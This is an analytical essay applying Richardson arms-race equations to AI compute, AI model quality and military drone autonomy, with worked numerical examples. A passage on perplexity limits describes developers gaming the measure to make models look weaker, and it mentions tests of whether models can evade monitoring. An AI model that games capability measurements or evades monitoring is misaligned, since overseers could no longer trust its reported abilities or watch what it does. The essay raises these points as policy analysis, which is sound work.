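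Each side's running total helped to predict what the other did next, as expected if there is a fear coefficient. But neither side's running total helped to predict its own later actions, so there was no sign of fatigue. The results were the same before, during and after the war. Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the data are inconsistent with Richardson's approach, since each side's own level influences its behaviour in every version of the model they consider.

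The case is better evidence about fighting than about arms races. Armies planned their offensives in advance and paused for the rainy season, and the equations include neither factor. The data are also scores for hostile acts, not counts of weapons. Beckmann and colleagues accept that their criticism may not apply to actual arms races.

They also simulated conflicts among three parties, each with its own attitude towards the others, and drew the coefficients at random. In a typical run of 100 conflicts, only 13 settled within 100 rounds. Because most ordinary rivalries do not explode, this result casts doubt on the extended model as a description of them. The result does not estimate how often real races settle, because states do not draw their coefficients at random and some of the unsettled conflicts might have settled in later rounds.

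### How early could anyone see a ceiling?

Even a reliable estimate of how one state reacts to another would not show where a build-up will stop. Suppose a stock starts at 1 and grows according to

dx/dt = 0.1x(1 − x/L)

where L is the ceiling. Growth begins at nearly 10% a year and slows as the stock approaches L.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
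| 20 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| 30 | 20.1 | 19.7 | 16.9 |
| 40 | 54.6 | 51.8 | 35.5 |
| 50 | 148 | 129 | 60 |

After 20 years, the stock with a ceiling of 100 is only 6% below the stock with no ceiling, while estimates of the Soviet nuclear arsenal at its peak differ by 12%.

In practice the difference is even harder to see, because nobody knows the true growth rate in advance. An analyst who assumed there was no ceiling would estimate growth of 9.7% a year instead of 10%. That curve stays within about 1.3% of the one with a ceiling of 100 for all 20 years. By year 50, however, it predicts a stock of 128, more than twice the actual 60.

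The analyst could try to calculate the ceiling from the slowdown. In the example, growth falls from 9.9% a year at the start to 9.3% after 20 years, which correctly implies a ceiling of about 100. But if the second figure were measured as 9.6%, the implied ceiling would be almost 200, and at 9.0% it would be about 66. At 9.9% or above, there would be no sign of a ceiling. Few military budgets, and even fewer weapons counts, are accurate enough to measure growth to within a third of a percentage point.

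Slowing percentage growth doesn't prove there is a ceiling either, because grievances in Richardson's linear model can also slow it in a race that never ends. A fall in the number of weapons added each year would be better evidence. In this example, that fall begins only in year 46, when the stock passes half its ceiling.

### The trouble with fitting saturating models

Caspary's model is also hard to estimate. Researchers can often turn a nonlinear model into a linear one by redefining the variables, for instance by taking logarithms, and then use standard linear methods. Rattinger explains that this is impossible for Caspary's curve because the unknown coefficients enter nonlinearly. A computer instead has to start from a guess at the coefficients and adjust it until the fit stops improving. When all the data come from well below the ceiling, very different values of C may fit almost equally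 well. Rattinger therefore recommends testing whether the relationship is linear before fitting a more complicated model.

Short series can also bias the coefficients. In a simple model where this year's arms are a fixed fraction of last year's, plus a random error, the usual estimate of that fraction tends to be too low. With only four observations, the estimate can average as little as 73% of the true value, though the bias is small when the true fraction is close to one. Underestimating the fraction makes fatigue look too strong and a race too stable. For races that are truly unstable, Rattinger reported that the estimates are sound in very large samples but knew of no results for small ones. Most arms races provide only small samples.

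Random errors that persist from year to year have the opposite effect. Suppose that 80% of a state's arms carry over from one year to the next, and that half of each year's error carries over too. The estimated fraction then tends to

(0.8 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.93

however much data there is. A disturbance that really halves in about three years would appear to take more than nine. Including other influences in the equation, such as the rival's arms, reduces the bias.

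A changing fear coefficient might be a sign of saturation, since a linear fit gives a smaller coefficient as a race moves along a flattening curve. Saturation might explain the breakdown between India and Pakistan, but nuclear weapons or a change of policy could have had the same effect. One test is whether the response weakens as the rival's arsenal grows and recovers when it shrinks, because the effect of a political change would probably not follow the size of the arsenal so closely.

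### A limit without a rival

*In Defence of Social Security Against National Security* (Levy and Elveren, 2025) fits a model with ceilings to American spending from 1960 to 2019. In the model, military spending competes with spending on health and education for a limited share of national income, using equations that biologists use for competing species. Each kind of spending has a ceiling that depends on average national income over previous years. The model does not include a foreign rival. The main finding is that military spending restricts civilian spending (a coefficient of 0.23) much more than civilian spending restricts military spending (0.04).

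Levy and Elveren's model follows the data closely, with an average error of about 0.2% of national income. But it has 32 fitted coefficients for two series of 60 yearly figures, and they allow the military growth rate and ceiling to change six times.

| Period | Military growth coefficient | Military ceiling, relative to average national income |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1965 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| 1965–67 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
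| 1968–79 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 1980–90 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| 1991–2000 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 2001–09 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| From 2010 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

A ceiling that falls by more than four-fifths and later more than triples is little help in predicting where spending will stop. Someone using the model in 2000 would have needed to foresee the September 2001 attacks and the wars that followed. The fitted model also averages national income over 30 years, the longest period Levy and Elveren allowed, which suggests that the data did not determine the length of that period either.

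Rivals may still matter even though the model succeeds without one. Levy and Elveren chose the dates of the changes to match events such as the Vietnam War, the Reagan build-up and the end of the Cold War, so the Soviet Union influences the model through those dates even though it does not appear in the equations. A fairer test would compare how well this model and one that includes Soviet spending predict years that were not used to estimate either.

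The effect of budget pressure is clearer in some countries with large debts. *Nonlinear fiscal multiplier controlling for policy and economic regimes* (2026) finds that defence spending in Italy, Spain and, to a lesser extent, Germany tends to return strongly to its usual level after a change. It explains that defence in an indebted country gets what is left after the rest of the budget. Part of the pattern comes from the statistical model, which represents occasional bursts of spending as large shifts followed by a strong return. Even where the return is real, its strength measures how quickly spending goes back to its usual level, which a government facing a serious threat may decide is too low.

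## Can compute, AI models and military autonomy be treated as stocks?

Compute is close to the kind of stock that arms-race models require, because chips can be counted and wear out. But most of it belongs to companies that use it to earn money. AI models are a much worse fit, since copying one costs almost nothing and developers have no agreed unit for measuring quality. Military autonomy is a stock if it means the number of autonomous weapons, but not if it means the extent to which commanders delegate decisions to machines.

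### Five conditions

A quantity can serve as x in Richardson's equation, dx/dt = ky − ax + g, only if it meets five conditions. Analysts must be able to count it in units that keep their meaning from year to year, or k and a have no fixed value. It must accumulate, so that what a state adds one year is still there the next. It must wear out or cost something to keep, or there is no fatigue term. Rivals must be able to observe it at least roughly, since a government cannot react to weapons it doesn't know about. More of it must also mean more military power, or a rival would have little reason to respond.

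Missiles meet these conditions well but not perfectly, because a missile count does not show how many warheads each missile carries. A candidate stock from AI only has to meet the conditions about as well as missiles do.

If a capability can't be measured in a stable unit, nobody can estimate the model's coefficients. A lack of wear or upkeep is less serious because the equations still work, but they then predict a plateau only if something else stops the build-up, such as a target level.

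### Counting compute

Analysts usually express the computing power of AI chips in H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from the research group Epoch AI, defines one as 1,979 trillion simple operations a second, the rated speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's shipments of Google-designed AI chips rose by about 65% in number between the second and third quarters of 2026 but doubled in computing power. A plain count of chips would understate this growth.

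The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents of AI compute in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* attributes about 5 million to Google, or a quarter of the world's compute, which implies a total closer to 20 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. Applied to a total of 20 million, those shares would give the United States about 14 million H100-equivalents and China about 2 million.

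These national shares count chips by location, and counting them by owner or user would give different results. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, but they rent much of it to others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI, which relies on rented capacity, was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly as much compute as there was in all of China. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which American export controls generally permit.

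Hardware totals also don't capture improvements in how well the hardware works. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power measured in simple operations grew only 2.6-fold. The larger figure accounts for memory and communication between chips. If the difference persisted for three years, a count in H100-equivalents would understate growth in the capacity to run agents by a factor of more than five.

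Better algorithms widen the difference further. Epoch AI explains that better software lets a developer train an equally capable model on less compute. Effective compute, which multiplies hardware by algorithmic efficiency, is therefore a better candidate for x. If one side's algorithms are three times as efficient as its rival's, its 2 million H100-equivalents are equivalent to 6 million of the rival's. But algorithms are much harder to observe than data centres, so rivals know less about each other's effective compute than about each other's hardware.

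A hardware measure can quickly stop indicating how powerful a model is. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, on the assumption that these would be the most powerful. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than that, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

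### Wear, and chips that earn money

AI chips become outdated faster than they break down. During a 54-day training run in 2024, Meta's 16,384 H100s had about 220 failures of chips or their memory. That rate would disable about 9% of the chips a year if every failure were permanent, but some were probably repairable. Large cloud companies depreciate their servers over about five or six years. The investor Michael Burry argued in 2025 that two or three years would be more realistic for AI chips. Clubic's *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* warns that new generations may make chips uncompetitive before they have paid for themselves.

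For now, the service life of AI chips hardly affects the total stock of computing power because most of it comes from recently sold chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chips sold in the past year provide 60% of all the computing power ever sold, and chips more than five years old provide only 1%. Scrapping every chip after three years instead of five would reduce the stock by about 5%.

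If sales stopped growing, the stock would eventually settle at five years' sales in one case and three years' sales, or 40% less, in the other. The assumed rate of wear could therefore determine the predicted level of a plateau, even though it makes no difference during the boom. War could also remove compute much faster than wear does. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) cites Iran's use of drones to target data centres.

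A missile costs money every year, whereas a chip can earn it. Suppose companies earn ρ a year on each unit of compute and spend it on more compute. The equation becomes

dx/dt = ky − (a − ρ)x + g

so revenue offsets fatigue. Two identical rivals with a fear coefficient of 0.2, a fatigue coefficient of 0.3 and a grievance of 1 settle at 10 if ρ is zero. They settle at 20 if ρ is 0.05. If ρ is 0.15, net fatigue is weaker than fear and the build-up has no limit. If ρ is above 0.3, each side's compute grows even without a rival. Revenue per chip would probably fall as companies installed more chips, so ρ need not stay constant.

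Much of today's growth in compute would continue without any fear of a rival state. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 served its products, which have around a billion users. Yearly capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion, according to Epoch AI, or about a third of what all governments spent on their armed forces in 2025. An analyst who fitted Richardson's equation to the compute of both countries could easily mistake growth driven by commercial demand for a reaction to the other country.

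The two countries also differ in how much revenue they can reinvest. China's six leading AI firms together earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Many of the earlier examples gave both sides identical coefficients for simplicity, but that would be a poor assumption here.

### What rivals can see, and what they should fear

A large data centre is hard to hide, and outsiders can estimate its capacity. Epoch AI, for instance, estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. National totals are less certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

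Smuggling adds to the uncertainty about how much compute China has. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's compute. If the other two-thirds is 1.3 million H100-equivalents, the total could be between 1.6 million and 2.9 million. That estimate covers only chips in China and, as Epoch AI notes, excludes foreign chips that Chinese customers use through the cloud.

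In Richardson's equation, misjudging the rival's stock, y, has the same effect as changing the fear coefficient. Suppose each of the two identical rivals above, without revenue from chips, overestimates the other's stock by 50%. Each then reacts as if its fear coefficient were 0.3 instead of 0.2, which equals the fatigue coefficient, so the equilibrium at 10 disappears. If only one side makes the mistake, there is still an equilibrium, but it moves to 20 for that side and about 17 for its rival.

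Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American perceptions of Chinese AI have this kind of bias. Benchmark tests consistently put Chinese models months behind American ones, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up or about to win. Qian thinks this is partly because they mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. More accurate compute figures might not help much if anxiety about losing the race determines which evidence people believe.

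Compute meets the last condition, military power, least well, because a chip used to answer customers' questions does not directly threaten anyone. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, distinguishes races in usable weapons from "latent" races in the resources behind them, such as chips, talent and industrial capacity. It classifies the American–Chinese competition over AI as primarily latent and argues that latent races are the kind most closely associated with pathways to war.

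Civilian resources that can be converted to military use have mattered before. In 1942 American carmakers stopped producing civilian cars and switched to tanks, military trucks and aircraft engines. Compute can switch to military use much faster than a factory can, because the same chips run civilian and military software. The armed forces still need suitable models, data and trained staff, but a rival may reasonably fear compute that is civilian today.

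How much a state should fear a rival's compute depends on how much of it the rival's government could use. Suppose the United States could divert 5% of its 14 million H100-equivalents to military work, and China 40% of its 2 million. China would then have slightly more military compute, 800,000 H100-equivalents against 700,000, despite a total only a seventh as large. These percentages are invented, but a national total can't be a good measure of military power without some estimate of the share available for military use.

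### Copies, quality and obsolescence

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, which anyone who has it can copy within hours. A state with one copy could make a million, so the number of copies doesn't measure the state's strength. How many copies can work at once depends on compute, which is already a separate stock. Models matter for their quality, meaning how well they perform a task and how much compute they need to do it.

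Clancy and Naugle suggest counting distinct frontier models by generation, as analysts count jet fighters. A small fleet of the latest fighters can defeat a larger fleet of much older ones. They therefore propose measuring national power by combining total compute with the number of frontier models in the latest generation, the last three generations and all generations.

AI models can be compared with fighters by generation, but not by number. A second fighter of the same type doubles the number that can fly, whereas a second model of similar quality may add little, because the state could have run more copies of the first. The second model might still provide insurance against a hidden flaw, and it would show that the country has more than one developer able to build such models, but the danger does not grow in proportion to the number of models. The measure also depends heavily on compute,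 and Clancy and Naugle do not model improvements in training efficiency.

The quality of AI models does not add up as missiles do, because two models that each solve half of a set of problems may solve the same half. But quality does not wear out either. A model file keeps working as long as someone has the hardware to run it, so a state's best AI model never gets worse by itself. If x is the quality of that model, the equation for x has no fatigue term, and x levels off only if improvement stops.

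A model does lose value relative to others. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate that the cost of a given level of performance falls by about 47% each quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. The fall is fastest for new abilities, at about 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% after two years. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that such benchmark results may not cover everything AI can do.

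These figures describe prices. They mean that a rival can soon buy the same performance cheaply, not that an old model loses 92% of its military usefulness in a year. Whether the rival's access matters depends on the task. A model that translates intercepted messages is as useful as before even if everyone has one, but a model that finds flaws in an enemy's software may become useless once the enemy has a similar model and has repaired the flaws.

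Staying ahead in AI has become more expensive even as the price of older abilities has fallen. The cost of training frontier language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to the Hindustan Times report. A state that wants to keep its lead therefore has to spend more each year on an advantage that soon becomes widely available. This spending resembles upkeep, but it is needed only because others keep advancing, and it would end if everyone stopped.

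### When a rival's model improves one's own

Releasing an AI model, unlike building a missile, may give a competitor a better one, because the competitor can train its own model on the released model's answers, a method called distillation. Developers can also copy methods that a leader has shown to work, steal secrets or read what researchers publish. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares these advantages to drafting in cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying behind the leader. It estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow so closely.

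The cross term, ky, then has a second meaning. In Richardson's model, a rival's arms increase a state's wish to arm. Here they increase its ability to do so, even if it feels no fear. A simple model shows the difference. Let L and F be the quality of the leader's and follower's best models, measured in months of progress at the frontier. The leader advances one month per month, and the follower advances according to

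dF/dt = 0.7 + 0.05(L − F)

The follower makes 0.7 months of progress per month through its own research, which is 0.3 less than the leader makes. Each month of lag adds 0.05 to the follower's monthly progress because it has more to learn from the leader. The gap therefore settles at 0.3/0.05, or six months. Without this learning, the gap would grow by 3.6 months every year.

If the leader slows to 0.85 months of progress a month, the gap shrinks to three months, but the follower also slows to 0.85. In the model, the follower slows because it has less to copy, though an observer might conclude that it had relaxed because it felt safer. The follower overtakes only if the leader's progress becomes slower than what the follower achieves through its own research.

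Holding models back can instead widen the leader's real lead. If the leader keeps advancing at full speed but releases each model six months later, the gap between released models remains six months, while the gap between the best models each side has, released or not, grows to 12. These numbers are illustrative. ChinaTalk argues that release delays would probably preserve the real American lead and might widen it, because Chinese developers would have less to follow. However, a follower with spies or other sources might not have to wait for the release.

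Policies that reduce fear would not necessarily reduce learning. Reassurance lowers the fear coefficient, but a developer that copies to save money will keep copying after its government stops worrying. Secrecy and security reduce learning, though they may increase fear by making the leader's progress harder to observe.

It is unclear which side's stock an open-weight model belongs to, because its developer has published the weights for others to use. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* gives the example of Airbnb, an American company that uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service. Part of America's apparent success in using AI therefore depends on Chinese models. A defence ministry would be more cautious than a travel company about using a rival's model, which might contain hidden weaknesses. For less sensitive work, though, the same model can increase both sides' capabilities.

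### Perplexity as a unit

An arms-race model in which x is quality still needs a unit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed one that developers could share. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text, so lower is better. A perplexity of four means that the model is as unsure, on average, as if it had to choose among four equally likely continuations. The logarithm of perplexity is called loss, and developers usually measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

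Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea at the end of the month. Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that has tracked progress for years, while models have outgrown many benchmarks.

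In December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to write code or solve scientific problems. The table shows figures from the reply, as IT之家 reports them. The capability score combines results from many benchmarks.

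| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) explains that GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but very different abilities, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but is less capable than o3. If x were loss, a rival would fear GPT-4.5 more than o3, and a limit on loss would stop GPT-4.5 first. Kaplan's comparison shows that loss alone cannot rank finished models, though loss may still be useful because a better pretrained model may gain more from reinforcement learning.

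Perplexity can rank models wrongly even when both are only answering questions. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that it does not always favour the more accurate model. For example, on ten questions with two possible answers each, one model might give the right answer a 90% chance on nine and a 0.1% chance on the tenth, while another gives it 60% on eight and 40% on two. The first gets nine right and the second eight, but the second has the better (lower) perplexity, 1.81 against 2.19, because a confident mistake raises perplexity sharply.

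Developers could also manipulate the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to text that contains a Z. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones. Under a limit, developers have a reason to make their models look weaker than they are, while a state that wants to deter a rival has a reason to exaggerate its capabilities.

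Developers' perplexity scores can be compared only if their models are tested on the same text. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could create a shared test fairly easily, and they support perplexity limits as one part of a larger system. The proposal does not yet have such a third party, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that it leaves open who would verify the scores and what developers must achieve before they may cross a limit.

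Perplexity is also a problem for an arms-race model because it cannot fall forever. No model can predict every word that someone will write, so there is a floor, though nobody knows where it is. A graph of loss would flatten near that floor even if small improvements still brought large gains in ability. Using loss as x could therefore produce a plateau caused by the unit of measurement rather than the buildup.

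Kaplan prefers several measures, including benchmarks of finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up research. Using several measures may be better for safety, but it does not provide a unit for x. To combine them into one number, modellers would have to decide how much weight to give each, and rivals might reasonably disagree about the weights.

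### Two meanings of military autonomy

An autonomous weapon, by the US Defense Department's definition, can select and attack targets after activation without further human intervention. Such weapons are physical objects, and in principle one can count them. In practice, most figures cover drones of all kinds. In November 2025 the US Army secretary, Daniel Driscoll, gave Reuters these estimates:

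| Country | Drones a year | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | About 4 million | Production |
| Russia | About 4 million | Production |
| United States | About 50,000 | Army purchases |
| China | More than 8 million | Possible production |

The figures are not strictly comparable, since one is a purchase and another is a capacity. They also change quickly. Vladimir Putin said Russia produced just over 1.5 million drones in 2024, and Driscoll wanted the US Army to buy at least a million within two to three years.

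Annual drone production is a flow, and the stock it builds up depends on how long drones last. Small attack drones do not last long at the front, where many fly only once. If Ukraine adds 4 million a year and a drone lasts one month on average, its stock settles at about 330,000, compared with a million if drones last three months. A country at peace that stores its drones could build up a larger stock from much lower production, although stored drones may become outdated as the other side learns to jam them.

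The number of drones does not show how many are autonomous. Pilots control most drones at the front by radio or fibre-optic cable. Some drones carry software that guides them over the last stretch to the target if jamming cuts the connection. A software update can add or remove this function, so the number of autonomous weapons can jump while the number of drones stays the same.

More drones usually mean more military power, but how an army uses them also matters. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia and used them to attack bombers at several air bases. A force that small would not show up in a drone count measured in millions. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, stress the practical knowledge that people acquire in war, such as how to evade countermeasures. Their example is Mexican cartels, whose drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020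 to 233 in 2022. Cartel members have reportedly also sought drone training in Ukraine's foreign legion, though after most of that increase. Such skill accumulates and spreads, but weapons counts do not measure it.

The second meaning of autonomy is how much commanders delegate to machines. One could measure it as the share of attacks that go ahead without a person approving the target. This share must level off because it cannot exceed 100%. But it is a policy, not a stock that a state builds up year by year. The crew of an American warship with the Aegis air-defence system can set the system to fire at incoming missiles automatically or to wait for approval, and change the setting in moments.

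Delegating control to software changes how much a state can do with the weapons it has. Suppose an army has 200,000 drones and 10,000 pilots. If each pilot flies one drone at a time, only 10,000 can be in the air at once. If software lets each pilot supervise 20, all 200,000 can fly at once. Usable force rises twentyfold while the stock stays the same, so delegation belongs in the equations as a multiplier on the stock, x. The multiplier could be below one if the software attacks the wrong targets or an enemy learns to deceive it.

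Fear can still lead militaries to delegate more decisions to machines. A commander who believes that the other side's machines fire within a second may not want to wait ten seconds for a human decision. Neither side can easily see how much the other has delegated, because a drone that needs human approval looks the same from outside as one that does not, so each may assume the worst and delegate more than it otherwise would. Delegation would stop rising once both sides had delegated every decision, but they could still add more weapons.

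| Condition | Compute | AI models | Military autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts can count it | Yes, although hardware totals miss efficiency | Copies mean nothing, and quality has no agreed unit | Weapons: yes, if one can tell which are autonomous. Delegation: only as a share |
| It accumulates | Yes | A state's best model does not get worse, but quality does not add up | Weapons: yes, if production exceeds losses. Delegation: no |
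| It wears out or costs money to keep | Yes, but revenue can outweigh the cost | It does not wear out, but quickly loses value relative to others | Weapons: yes, very fast in war. Delegation: no |
| Rivals can observe it | Partly | Released models, yes; secret ones, hardly | Weapons: partly. Delegation: hardly |
| More of it means more military power | Only if the armed forces can use it | Better models, usually; more copies, only with more compute | Weapons: usually. Delegation: only if the machines are reliable |

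## Would a military AI build-up level off?

Most limits on a military AI build-up are rising, so they are more likely to slow it than to end it. Commercial demand and AI's own contribution to research can also keep AI growing without a rival, in which case the growth would not stop just because fear of a rival had levelled off.

### Power, chips and capital

Electricity looks like the firmest limit. An H100, the chip used as the unit of AI compute, draws about 700 watts, or roughly 1,400 with the rest of the server and the cooling. If all of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents drew 1,400 watts, they needed about 28 gigawatts at the start of 2026, less than 1% of the roughly 3,500 gigawatts that the world's power stations generate on average. But AI compute has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, and with no gain in efficiency, AI would need as much electricity as the world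 generates today in a little over five years.

The limit is rising, though. Suppose AI's share of electricity stops growing, but each year the world generates 4% more electricity and chips become 40% more energy-efficient. Compute could still grow by about 46% a year, doubling in less than two years. Electricity would then slow the build-up a great deal without making it level off.

Countries also face different limits. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States but has only about a seventh as much AI compute, largely because American export controls restrict its access to advanced chips.

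Chip shortages have already produced an apparent plateau in pretraining compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less pretraining compute than its predecessor. OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and continuing the earlier trend would have used about half of them for three months. Researchers had also found cheaper ways to improve models. By the end of the year OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so a training run of that size would have needed only about 15% of its capacity. Someone tracking only pretraining compute would have seen a build-up level off, even though capability and chip supply kept rising.

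The earlier trend was too fast to continue. Each GPT model had used about 100 times as much compute as its predecessor. Releasing such a model every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold a year. An Epoch AI analyst told Transformer that such growth was unrealistic. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, a hundredfold increase takes five years.

Capital is a softer limit. The world's yearly capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion, or about 0.9% of world income, compared with 2.5% for military spending. If it doubled every year, it would pass 10% of today's world income in less than four years. Investors probably wouldn't pay for that unless AI was also making the world much richer, but a frightened government might. Ukraine, which is at war, spends 40% of its national income on its military.

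Clancy and Naugle combine several such limits in a qualitative model of national AI power. A country with plenty of chips can still run short of electricity, water or skilled workers, and because each takes a different amount of time to expand, the scarcest one may change from year to year. They expect S-shaped growth, which continues for longer if the country can draw on foreign resources. A threatened state also tries to raise its own limits and lower its adversary's. The S-shape is an assumption, and the model has no numbers from which to estimate where growth would flatten.

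### What armed forces can use

Armed forces will probably reach the limit of how much AI they can absorb before they run out of chips or money. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, slightly more than 1% of the world's yearly capital spending on AI. To absorb a system, an army has to test it, train people to use it, connect it to older equipment and decide who is responsible when it fails.

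War can raise this limit quickly, as Ukraine's drone production shows. Kempkey and colleagues point out that combat shortens the time from prototype to demonstrated effect and gives every rival less time to plan.

A limit on absorption also restricts the number of systems more than their quality. An army that can handle only 400 systems can still install better software on them, so its capability may keep growing after the number of systems levels off.

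A state might also stop because more AI would not make it safer. James Fearon, whose model of arming explained why equal rivals stop building, argues this in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can match people across most tasks. Fearon doubts that even AGI could destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one strike or provide a perfect defence against them. The attacker could not rehearse under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons.

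If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state needs enough AI to keep its deterrent safe, and any more adds little protection against invasion. This is the best argument that a buildup would level off even without scarcity. But as Karl Mueller argues in the same collection, stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is close to a disarming strike will keep building, or attack first.

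### Do returns diminish?

Diminishing returns could slow AI progress even if power, chips and money were plentiful. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test of how well AI agents turn money into research progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the test in July 2026. Six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model after volunteers had already made that training more than 30 times faster. Human contributors needed about $2,500 for each further 1% gain in speed. The best two AI models gained only 1% and 1.5%, with budgets of up to $10,000 per run.

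METR calculated the budget at which spending on an AI agent and spending on a person would produce the same improvement. The agent is the better choice only below that budget, which ranged from zero to $3,300. Agents therefore reached diminishing returns sooner than people did, but the older models made no real progress, so this limit was rising too. The result is also weak evidence about research as a whole, because it comes from one small, heavily optimized problem.

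### Why software may bring increasing returns

Software can make weapons cheaper on average as more are built. If a targeting program costs $1 billion to write and each drone costs $10,000 to build, a fleet of 10,000 costs $110,000 per drone, while a fleet of a million costs $11,000 per drone. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

Brito and Intriligator (1999) argued in *Increasing returns to scale and the arms race* that electronics, computers and software had made increasing returns a feature of modern weapons production. They wanted to replace Richardson's model, which assumes constant or diminishing returns. With increasing returns, a race can have several stable equilibria, and both sides are better off at a lower one.

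A small change to Richardson's equations shows how this can happen. Two identical rivals with a fear coefficient of 0.1, a fatigue coefficient of 0.3 and a grievance of 1 settle at 5 weapons each. Now let weapons cost half as much once a state has more than 10. The same money then buys twice as many, so above 10 the equation is

dx/dt = 2(ky + g) − ax

and the rivals can also settle at 20. Equal stocks below 10 fall or rise to 5, and those above 10 move to 20. At the higher equilibrium each side spends twice as much a year as at the lower one, and neither has an advantage to show for it.

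An agreement to cut stocks from 20 to just under 10 would let them fall to 5 without further cuts by treaty, but only if weapons become expensive again. If the cost stays low, the rivals return to 20. Closing a shipyard can make warships expensive again because its skilled workers leave, but a government that scraps its drones still has the software, so the cost of replacing them can stay low. Agreements on software-based weapons are therefore more likely to work if they are reached before both sides have paid to develop the weapons.

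Expectations can undermine even an early agreement, because a state that expects its rival to reach the point where costs fall may decide to get there first. Intriligator and Brito (2000), in *Arms Races*, therefore call for models that include both increasing returns and more sophisticated forecasts of the other side's weapons.

The two economists later became more pessimistic. They argue that the cost of weapons limited the Anglo-German naval race and the American–Soviet missile race, and that modern technology has weakened this constraint. They think a stable equilibrium is unlikely where social, human and intellectual capital matter more than physical capital. Their account of the two races is open to question, because Germany in 1913 and the United States in the 1970s stopped adding weapons they could still afford.

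Algorithms don't wear out or cost money to store, as missiles do, so a state whose strength lies in knowledge has a low fatigue coefficient. If the fatigue coefficient in the example falls from 0.3 to 0.05, it is smaller than the fear coefficient, and the equilibrium at 5 disappears even at the original price.

Arms control is harder in this case because the race would not settle at a lower level. An agreement would have to hold the stocks down for as long as it lasted, and growth would resume when it lapsed. It could still give the two governments time to reduce their fear of each other.

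### When AI helps to build AI

Existing knowledge may also speed up the creation of more. The equation below is an invented illustration, with numbers chosen for simplicity and not estimated from data:

dx/dt = cx^φ − ax

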